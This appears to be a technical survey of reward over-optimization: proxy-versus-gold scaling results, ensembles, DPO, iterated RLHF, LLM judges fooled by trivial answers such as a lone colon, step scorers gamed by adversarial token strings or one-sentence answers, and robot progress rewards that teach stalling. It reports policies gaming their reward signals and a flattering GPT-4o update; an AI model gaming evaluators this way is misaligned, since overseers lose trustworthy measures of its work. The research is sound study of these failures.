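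In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold model with 8 billion parameters predicted 75.2% of held-out human choices, which gives a rough idea of the gap. Some of the misses reflect disagreement between people, who typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). But the 75.2% figure applies to ordinary answers, and optimization tends to produce unusual ones.

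The rise and fall itself is well replicated in this synthetic setting. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with a different model family, using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion.

### Ensembles and their shared blind spots

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

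Suppose four reward models score a bad answer 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and a fifth mistakenly scores it 2.0. All five score a better answer 0.5. Averaging selects the bad answer because its mean is higher, at 0.6. Both cautious rules select the better answer, because the bad answer's lowest score is 0.2 and subtracting half the variance lowers its mean to 0.35.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules against a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate human disagreement, they also ran the tests with a quarter of the training labels reversed. For best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean still showed some when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization.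 A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained reward models on human choices about summaries and chatbot answers, and on labelled data about factual consistency. In some ensembles, the reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the later training on these data. In others, they started from language models pretrained separately with different random seeds. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

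The more varied ensembles worked better. In best-of-N summarization, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in 90% of cases with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But reinforcement learning still found errors that all the members shared:

- The share of chatbot answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
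- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal these errors, because every member scores the bad answers highly. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimization leads.

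The choice of evaluator also affected how much damage was detected. Replacing the larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data, with a separately trained language model revealed more cases where further optimization lowered quality. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining and learned from synthetic labels, so the ensembles' success may not carry over to human preferences.

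### Preference training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on the choices. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the earlier formula for the policy that maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r = β log(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt

Here β is the penalty coefficient, and the constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the choices, so the policy contains an implicit reward model.

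Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, with seven penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With weak penalties, models often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates from these comparisons well.

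Penalizing length didn't solve the problem, although long answers are a common way to exploit preference data. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, for models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on test pairs had no discernible relationship to how well the policy performed.

### Refreshing the reward model

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

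R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most versions the gains faded after three rounds, and every version still had a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth.

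Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds mattered more than any other choice tested. Reward models trained on all the data so far led to much higher gold scores than those trained on only the newest batch or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, because policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. These results don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula, since the accumulating data also improved the reward models and so probably changed α and β.

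### Generative judges and trivial answers

The reward models described so far output only a number. A *generative judge* is a language model that writes its verdict in words, which the training program converts into a reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) reports that generative judges are often better than models that output only a number at choosing between solutions to reasoning problems. Generative judges can still have errors that are very easy to exploit.

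*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such an error, discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question, a correct reference answer and the policy's answer, and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept approving them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten trivial answers to questions from five collections covering mathematics and general reasoning. The answers included a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The table compares the judges' false-positive rates with their agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

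| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The 72B judge agreed with people more often than the 7B judge did, but accepted trivial answers five times as often. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers can't detect this weakness, because few of them are as trivial as a single colon. In the worst case, two other leading models of the time, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, accepted trivial answers 37.3% and 57.7% of the time. Newer judges may do better.

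Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts helped the 72B judge somewhat, but raised the 7B judge's average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked better in mathematics. It reduced the 72B judge's rate on one set of school problems from 87.6% to zero, possibly because a judge that sees the question starts solving it instead of grading the answer. On general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% in one collection but only from 62.3% to 50.1% in the other.

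Retraining the judge was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 existing examples. The ten test strings weren't among the added examples, so the judge had learned to reject a broader class of empty answers. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), retraining a judge on attacks cut false positives during policy training by 94%, and those that remained were coherent but incorrect solutions, which are harder to notice than a lone colon.

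### Whether scale has reduced the effect

Larger reward models and more data have reduced overoptimization in controlled experiments, but size alone hasn't reliably removed it. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the score a reward model gave its own best-of-N selections with the scores separately pretrained models gave them. The gap persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. In 2025, OpenAI still had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

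The evidence on policy size is mixed. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues didn't see this when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest was less prone to it. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which used a different training objective, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 6.9-billion one behaved more like the 1-billion one.

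Larger judges don't consistently produce fewer false positives. In the Qwen2.5 family, false positives were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that judge was too weak to be useful. They rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The largest test of data size is recent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first proved an upper limit for an idealized case with normally distributed gold rewards:

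gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others. The best of many normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, as in the earlier example of choosing a grip.

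The highest gold score reached with each dataset was close to linear in √(log M), even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

If the fitted line continues, further gains will require far more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

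The theory bounds the height of the peak but doesn't explain why the gold score falls afterwards. Its idealized proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data, so optimizing it harder would never lower the average gold score. Real proxies lack this property for unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no human judges and no trained policy, so it is still unknown whether the same pattern holds in full reinforcement learning.

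## Experiments on step-by-step scoring of reasoning

Process reward models score every step of a solution, so they can help show where a long solution went wrong, which a reward model that scores only whole answers can't do. Step scores give search and training more detailed guidance, but they also give a policy more scores to inflate.

### Two meanings of a step score

In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish process reward models that predict whether a step is correct from those that predict how likely the solution is to reach the right answer after that step. The two predictions can conflict. Suppose a language model has to solve (x − 9)/(x + 1) = 2, whose solution is x = −11, and succeeds 60% of the time from the question alone. The table shows four possible first steps, with made-up chances of success after each.

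| First step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Multiply both sides by x + 1 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Square both sides | Yes | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Write x − 9 = 2x + 1 | No | 0.05 | −0.55 |

Squaring both sides is a valid step, but it introduces a false solution, x = 7/3, that the model may then report. Restating the question is also valid but makes no progress.

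Labels for correctness usually come from people, as in PRM800K, a public dataset of human judgements on individual steps. A program can produce labels for the chance of success by having a language model finish the solution many times from the same step and counting the correct answers. This is cheaper than human labelling, but the label depends on the model that finishes the solutions, just as a value function depends on a policy.

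Step scores help to choose among finished solutions. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, a process reward model picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model, which scores only the complete solution. But a scorer's accuracy at spotting errors imperfectly predicts how useful it is. In the survey's own tests of six scorers, one with only moderate accuracy ranked first in four of six comparisons of search and selection.

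The benefit for training is less clear. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier step scorers with automatic labels improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2% when they supplied the rewards for training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's developers later listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

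### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues argue that the reward for a step should be the change in the chance of success, as in the last column of the table. They measure it with a second policy, the *prover*:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Here s is the question with the steps written so far, a is the next step, and μ is the prover. V^μ(s) is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer from s, and Q^μ(s, a) is its chance after step a. The policy π that is learning then receives, for each step,

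Q^π(s, a) + α·A^μ(s, a)

where Q^π is its own chance of success after the step and α sets the weight of the progress term.

If the policy served as its own prover, the update would be equivalent to using the outcome reward alone, because standard training already compares each step with the policy's average chance of success from the same state. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds regardless of the step, so the measured change is close to zero in both cases.

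Setlur and colleagues obtained useful provers by giving the policy K attempts and counting a success if any attempt was correct. If the policy's chance of success on one attempt is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the policy's chance is 0.20 after one candidate step and 0.40 after another. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.59 and 0.87, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.28. With K = 32, both chances are almost 1 and the gap is less than 0.001. In search experiments with a policy of 2 billion parameters, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

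A prover can also be weaker than the policy it helps. When a 27-billion-parameter policy searched for solutions, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped more than using the policy as its own prover. The paper's theory explains this result, because the prover's success rate affects the guaranteed improvement only through two quantities. The improvement grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps differently.

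The researchers trained networks to predict this progress and tested them on competition mathematics. A search that kept the most promising partial solutions at each step was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters scored more than 7% higher than policies trained on the outcome reward alone, and the smaller one learned about six times faster. These gains came from progress scores added to an outcome reward, so they don't show that progress scores could replace it.

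Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In the example above, restating the question would earn 0.60 under this reward and nothing under the progress reward. After rephrasing, the policy correctly gave 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n, but on another problem it gave −2 for an expression that equals −12.

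The progress reward for a step is the change in the prover's chance of success, which makes it a potential difference. If these chances are exact, the changes over a whole solution add up to the final outcome, 1 or 0, minus the chance at the start, so extra steps can't increase the total. But the shaping theorem doesn't fully cover this method, because the training update credits each step only with its own change. A step that helps the prover can therefore earn credit even if the policy can't build on it. The learned estimates of progress also contain errors.

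### Three tests of open step scorers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested scorers of both kinds in *Reward Under Attack*. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) predicts the chance of success, and the researchers used its score for the last step as the solution's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score instead.

GPT-4o first edited existing solutions or the questions attached to them. The table gives the average change in score for six of the eight kinds of edit.

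| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add unnecessary words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely affected either scorer, as one would hope. A solution to a different question should lose almost all its score, but neither scorer's average drop came close to that. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably catching unrelated questions and Qwen as mostly missing them, which is inconsistent with the larger average drop for Qwen. Some solutions may have had low scores to begin with, which would limit how far the averages could fall.

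Next, the researchers used the scorers' gradients to find strings of tokens that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They added the same strings to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With 100 added tokens, the average score from the small Skywork model rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Many nearby strings also produced high scores, so the exploit didn't depend on one exact sequence.

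The strings had little effect on the other two scorers. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's average score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The strings came after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen, because an error-finding scorer would otherwise have reached the mistake before the string could have any effect.

Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems, using a scorer's output as the only reward.

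| Scorer used as reward | Score during training | Accuracy | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solution |
| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | A single sentence with no mathematics |

The single sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It is almost identical to one of the trivial answers that Zhao and colleagues used to fool language-model judges.

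The policy completely exploited the Qwen scorer, even though the scorer had resisted the token attack. The attack had to raise the score of a solution that already contained an error, but the policy could leave out the solution. The scorer checks for the first error, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim has none for it to detect. Passing an adversarial test is therefore evidence only against the kind of exploit tested.

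The policy trained on Skywork's scores failed in a less obvious way. To measure how much of its gain in score came from style, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). Accuracy was too low for correct solutions to explain most of the rest.

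Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. The comparison isn't exact, because that test used the larger Skywork model. Still, it suggests that a policy can learn a style that a scorer overrates, even if the scorer is insensitive to style on ordinary text. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions too would have been a useful control.

### What the flat accuracy shows

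Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. The scores are good evidence of a serious fault. Whatever else the policy might have learned, a score above 0.8 is a large error when almost all the solutions are wrong, and so is a perfect score for an empty sentence.

The flat accuracy is much weaker evidence that training on step scores prevents a policy from learning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means the model solved about one. A model this small would rarely have reached a correct final answer, so it might have learned almost nothing from an outcome reward either. The experiment did not include a run trained on an outcome reward for comparison.

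Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on harder ones. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, extended what they could do, but training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which they almost never solved, did not.

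A fairer test of Tiwari and colleagues' broader conclusion would use problems that the policy already solves perhaps a third of the time, and would train a second copy of the policy on correct answers alone. The difference in final accuracy between the two copies would measure how much the step scores harm performance.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a reward for correct steps to the reward for a correct answer, which raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. A program computed the step reward by comparing the model's work with the known structure of the solution. The experiment shows that accurate step scores can improve training, but it doesn't test whether a learned scorer can provide them safely.

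### Taking the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues identified the usual practice of adding up step scores as the main cause of exploitation of the scorer. Their scorer, trained on PRM800K, gave negative scores to incorrect steps. When the policy maximized the sum of future scores, training collapsed almost immediately. In one example, the update made three well-scored thinking steps more likely and the flawed solution steps less likely, which would teach the policy to think about a problem without solving it.

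Their remedy is to score a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If an answer has three planning steps that each score 0.8 and a wrong solution step that scores −0.5, the sum is 1.9 and the minimum is −0.5. Seven more such planning steps would raise the sum to 7.5 but leave the minimum unchanged. The method penalizes the steps before the worst one for leading to it, and neither rewards nor penalizes the steps after it.

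With this change, policies trained only on step scores matched the accuracy of policies trained on correct final answers in about 30% of the training steps. This is the clearest evidence that a learned step scorer can be a useful reward on its own. Adding 10% verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer matches the known one, produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

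Scoring an answer by its minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but a policy can still gain by saying very little. In the example, leaving out the wrong step raises the minimum from −0.5 to 0.8. Cheng and colleagues saw policies whose answers shrank to a single step or to none, and they changed the baseline used in training to counter the single-step case. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum with the Qwen scorer, and their policy's answers still shrank to one sentence.

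Checks on the final answer can also fail. Cheng and colleagues found that long, highly repetitive answers sometimes passed the check, and that these false positives made training collapse within five updates.

### Making step rewards depend on the outcome

Another fix is to give the step reward only when the final answer is correct. Liu and colleagues describe two such methods. Posterior-GRPO, for writing code, adds the step reward only if the program works. PAPO, for mathematics, uses step scores only to compare correct solutions with one another. An empty sentence receives no reward under either method. A policy may still learn to write correct solutions in a style that the scorer overrates, but this does much less harm.

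The PAPO paper also tested simpler rewards. Training on step scores alone led to exploitation and collapse. Multiplying the step score by the outcome reward gave only small and inconsistent improvements over the outcome reward alone.

The protection makes the reward less informative on hard problems. If a policy solves one problem in a thousand, a step reward that requires a correct answer is almost always zero, so it provides little feedback where detailed feedback would be most useful. Setlur and colleagues' method rewards useful steps even in failed solutions, but it depends on the accuracy of the progress estimates.

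Liu and colleagues list a gentler alternative, the "delta" method, which rewards changes in the step score. Like a potential, the score then adds to the reward only when it rises. A related method, "clip", limits how much reward high-scoring steps can accumulate. Neither method protects against a false score for the finished solution.

Agents trained on a step reward may neglect the outcome even when it is also rewarded. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained on both rewards, with a fixed weight on the step reward. After the thirtieth update, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit. They did worse than agents trained on the outcome alone on all but one type of task.

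Lowering the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agents could learn useful habits from the step scores early on, and later training depended only on the outcome. This schedule requires a reliable outcome reward, and the right time to switch may differ between tasks.

### Learned progress under a proof checker

Formal proof search gives a learned progress measure a safer role, because a program checks the finished proof. LeanProgress, the predictor of remaining proof steps built by George and colleagues, helps to decide which partial proof to extend next. The search ranks each one by

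αN + (1 − α)P

where P is based on the probability that a language model gave to the steps so far, and N is the predicted number of remaining steps, rescaled so that fewer steps give a higher value. The weight α determines how much the search relies on the prediction.

| Weight on predicted progress (α) | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

Giving the prediction moderate weight helped, but a search guided by the prediction alone proved fewer than half as many theorems as one that ignored it. This may be because the network learned only from states along the shortest proof found for each theorem, so it saw no dead ends. A search that always extends the proof with the fewest predicted steps will tend to choose dead ends that look short, for the same reason that choosing the best-scoring grip favours overrated grips.

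The predictions also depend on the prover that produced the training data. Their average error was 5.08 steps when the network received only the current state, and 3.15 when it also received the earlier proof steps. The shortest way to finish a proof depends only on the current state, so the earlier steps probably help by indicating how this prover is likely to continue.

Even so, a moderate weight made the search more efficient. The prover solved 42.9% of the theorems with the predictor and eight candidate steps, slightly more than with 32 candidates and no predictor. It solved 47.2% with the predictor and 128 candidates.

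Lean checks every proof, so even the 18.5% result reflected only a failure to find proofs within two minutes. By contrast, when Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited its scorer, the training process recorded the empty sentence as a perfect solution.

AlphaProof and the 2026 system IneqAgent divide the work between a progress estimate and Lean in the same way.

George and colleagues suggest using their predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning. This would be riskier for the prover's performance, because training could lead the prover towards states whose remaining steps the network underestimates. Using the negative of the prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end of every attempt, would not change which prover is best, as long as the main reward still came from Lean.

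### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean certifies the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. One of George and colleagues' example problems is the equation (x − 9)/(x + 1) = 2, where x is a real number. Suppose someone translating the problem into Lean mistakenly declares x as a natural number. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero and division drops the remainder, so the left side equals 0 for every x and the equation has no solution. Because any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, Lean would accept a proof that the equation implies x = 1,000.

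Search can make translation mistakes more likely to affect the result. Suppose a system translates a problem in 20 different ways and reports the first version it proves. A translation that contains an impossible assumption may well be the easiest to prove, so the system will tend to select it and report a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

A program can catch this mistake by searching for a value of x that satisfies the assumptions. Other mistakes are harder to detect, since a translation with consistent assumptions may still omit a case or state a weaker result than the original. Someone who understands the original problem then has to compare the two statements, because Lean checks only the formal one.

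## Robots trained on their own progress estimates

A robot practising a physical task has no equivalent of Lean to check whether it has finished. A person can watch every attempt, or an engineer can fit sensors for each new task, but both are expensive. Two systems from 2025 instead each use a single learned progress measure, both to reward the robot and to decide when it has succeeded. Their formulas for turning progress into reward differ, and the paper on the later system argues that the earlier formula is a trap.

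### Rewarding the fall in predicted steps to go

Ghasemipour and colleagues started from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on recorded demonstrations to choose the demonstrator's next action and to predict how many time steps remain until the goal. One copy of the trained model became the policy and kept learning. They froze another copy and used it as the scorer. If d is the scorer's predicted number of steps to go, a move from s to s′ earns

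d(s) − d(s′)

A push that lowers the prediction from 30 steps to 26 earns 4, and a push that raises it to 33 earns −3.

An attempt ends when d falls to a very small threshold, when time runs out, or when a person stops it. The group found this threshold much more reliable than a separate yes-or-no success classifier. Training makes each action more or less likely according to the discounted rewards (γ = 0.9) that followed it. The method has no critic, so it avoids the loop in which a critic learns from its own inflated estimates.

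In the main real-world test, robots pushed coloured blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". One person supervised three or four robots at once, resetting a table when a block fell off or the blocks had not been shuffled for about five minutes, and gave the robots no labels. Over about 20 hours of practice, success rose from 62–63% to 87–88%. There were only about 3% as many practice attempts as demonstrations of this kind in the full dataset. Robots that learned from a fifth of the demonstrations and then practised did far better than robots that only imitated four fifths of them.

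The paper doesn't explain how the group judged success on the real robots when measuring these rates. If the group relied even partly on the learned success test, the test's errors could have inflated the rates.

The scorer also worked on an object missing from the robot demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when pushed, success rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours. This probably depended on the scorer's earlier training on images and text. In simulation, scorers that started from random weights gave erratic results and hardly improved the policy when demonstrations were few.

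In their simulated insertion task, where the cameras could not show full insertion, the researchers added a small bonus from the simulator when the peg reached the end of the socket. With this bonus, 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts gave better results than 10,000 demonstrations. The experiment supports using learned progress alongside a true success signal, but it doesn't show that learned progress is enough for insertion.

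The paper's limitations section reports that success can fall if training continues past its peak. It does not settle the cause, but suggests better stopping rules or stronger limits on how far the policy can change. One plausible cause is that the scorer is frozen and so is not trained on the new states the improving policy reaches. The section also warns that failures may lie outside the demonstration data. Someone still has to measure true success to know when to stop, because the scorer's reward may keep rising after success starts to fall.

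### What a plain progress difference rewards

Let Φ stand for progress, which in this system is −d. The reward is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Potential-based shaping would multiply Φ(s′) by γ. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) shows what the missing factor does:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ)Φ(s′) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The bracketed term is a shaping bonus, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), determines what the robot learns to do by rewarding it at every step for the level of progress it has reached.

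Ghasemipour and colleagues give this decomposition and consider it an advantage, because it encourages the robot to stay near states from which the demonstrator does well. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same objective in *Robo-Dopamine* but call it a "semantic trap", arguing that a robot can collect reward by staying in a state with high progress instead of finishing the task.

Whether this happens depends on how risky it is to finish. A robot at 0.9 that can finish with certainty gains 0.1 by doing so and nothing by waiting, so the plain difference favours finishing. Now suppose that an attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise drops progress to 0.5. Its expected reward is

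0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.15

and waiting is better. The table compares this with two other rewards, for γ = 0.99 and a robot that stays at 0.5 if it fails. The potential of the completed task is zero, as the shaping theorem requires.

| Reward | Try once | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Plain progress difference | −0.15 | 0 |
| 1 for completion | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 for completion, plus potential-based shaping | −0.40 | −0.90 |

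Potential-based shaping penalizes a waiting robot by 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.009 per step, which adds up to 0.90. The plain difference has an extra term, 0.01 × 0.9, that exactly cancels each step's penalty, so the robot loses no reward by waiting.

A robot that can recover and try again faces a weaker trap. Suppose it returns from 0.5 to 0.9 on the k-th step after a failed attempt. Repeated attempts are then better than waiting if γ^k is above 0.75. This allows up to 28 steps for recovery when γ = 0.99 and up to two when γ = 0.9.

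### Why the plain difference worked for pushing blocks

The trap also depends on what the progress measure represents. Tan and colleagues divide each successful demonstration into stages, then label each frame by its position in the demonstration. A label of 0.9 doesn't reflect the chance that the next move will fail, but a predicted number of remaining steps can, if the demonstrations contain mistakes and recoveries.

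Suppose the demonstrator's next move finishes the task half the time and otherwise leaves 20 more steps. The correct prediction before the move is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 steps. The plain difference now gives a reward of 11 for success and 11 − 20 = −9 for failure, so trying averages +1, while waiting gives 0. If the prediction is exact, the demonstrator's policy averages +1 at every state, because the expected number of remaining steps falls by one per step.

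A less skilled robot may still learn to wait. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is 11p − 9(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 45%. At 30%, it is −3. The prediction describes the demonstrator's chances, and the robot's own chances may be worse.

Pushing blocks was a favourable case for the plain difference. A poor push usually wastes a little time, whereas inserting a peg combines a risky last move with a large setback. The block-pushing robots also succeeded in over 60% of attempts before they practised, and they practised only briefly against the frozen scorer. Neither paper tests these explanations separately, but the explanations show how the formula can work for one task and fail for another.

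### Robo-Dopamine's measure and its ablation

The progress measure in Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model that compares images from before and after a move, usually from several cameras. Tan and colleagues trained it on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. For a forward move, it predicts the share of the remaining distance covered, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 50%. For a backward move, it predicts the share of earlier progress lost, so going from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −50%. This keeps the accumulated estimate between 0 and 1.

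Errors can still build up over many comparisons. The system therefore averages the accumulated estimate with two others, one from comparing the present images with the start and one from comparing them with the goal. A single demonstration adapts the model to a new task. The full reward is

completion reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the completion reward is 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise.

On three real tasks, the full system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. Without "policy-invariant shaping", success fell to 41.3%. Tan and colleagues report that the robots reached good-enough states and then stagnated, as we would expect from the trap.

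The paper doesn't specify whether plain differences replaced the reduced system's whole reward formula, including the completion reward, or only the shaping part. In the worked case, adding a completion reward of 1 to the plain difference makes an attempt worth −0.15 + 0.50 = 0.35, which is better than waiting. The 43.7-point drop could therefore come partly from losing the completion reward. A run with the completion reward and plain differences would show how much the factor γ contributes.

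Comparisons with a completion reward alone measure the benefit of shaping more directly.

| Setting | Reward | Final success | Attempts to reach 80% of final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ten tasks | Completion only | 79.9% | 560 |
| Simulation, ten tasks | With shaping | 81.0% | 395 |
| Real robots, eight tasks | Completion only | 68.0% | 183 |
| Real robots, eight tasks | With shaping | 95.2% | 150 |

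In simulation, shaping cut the number of attempts by 29% and barely changed final success. This fits the theorem that shaping can affect how fast a robot learns but not which policy is best. Shaping made a larger difference on real robots, perhaps because their training was short and slower learners had less time to catch up. People also stepped in to correct the real robots' unsafe actions, so those robots did not learn from the progress estimate alone.

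### A success test built from the same estimate

The shaping theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the base reward, whatever that reward is. To let real robots practise without constant supervision, Tan and colleagues give the completion reward when the system's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. The base reward is therefore learned too, and the robot receives the full reward even if the estimate is wrong.

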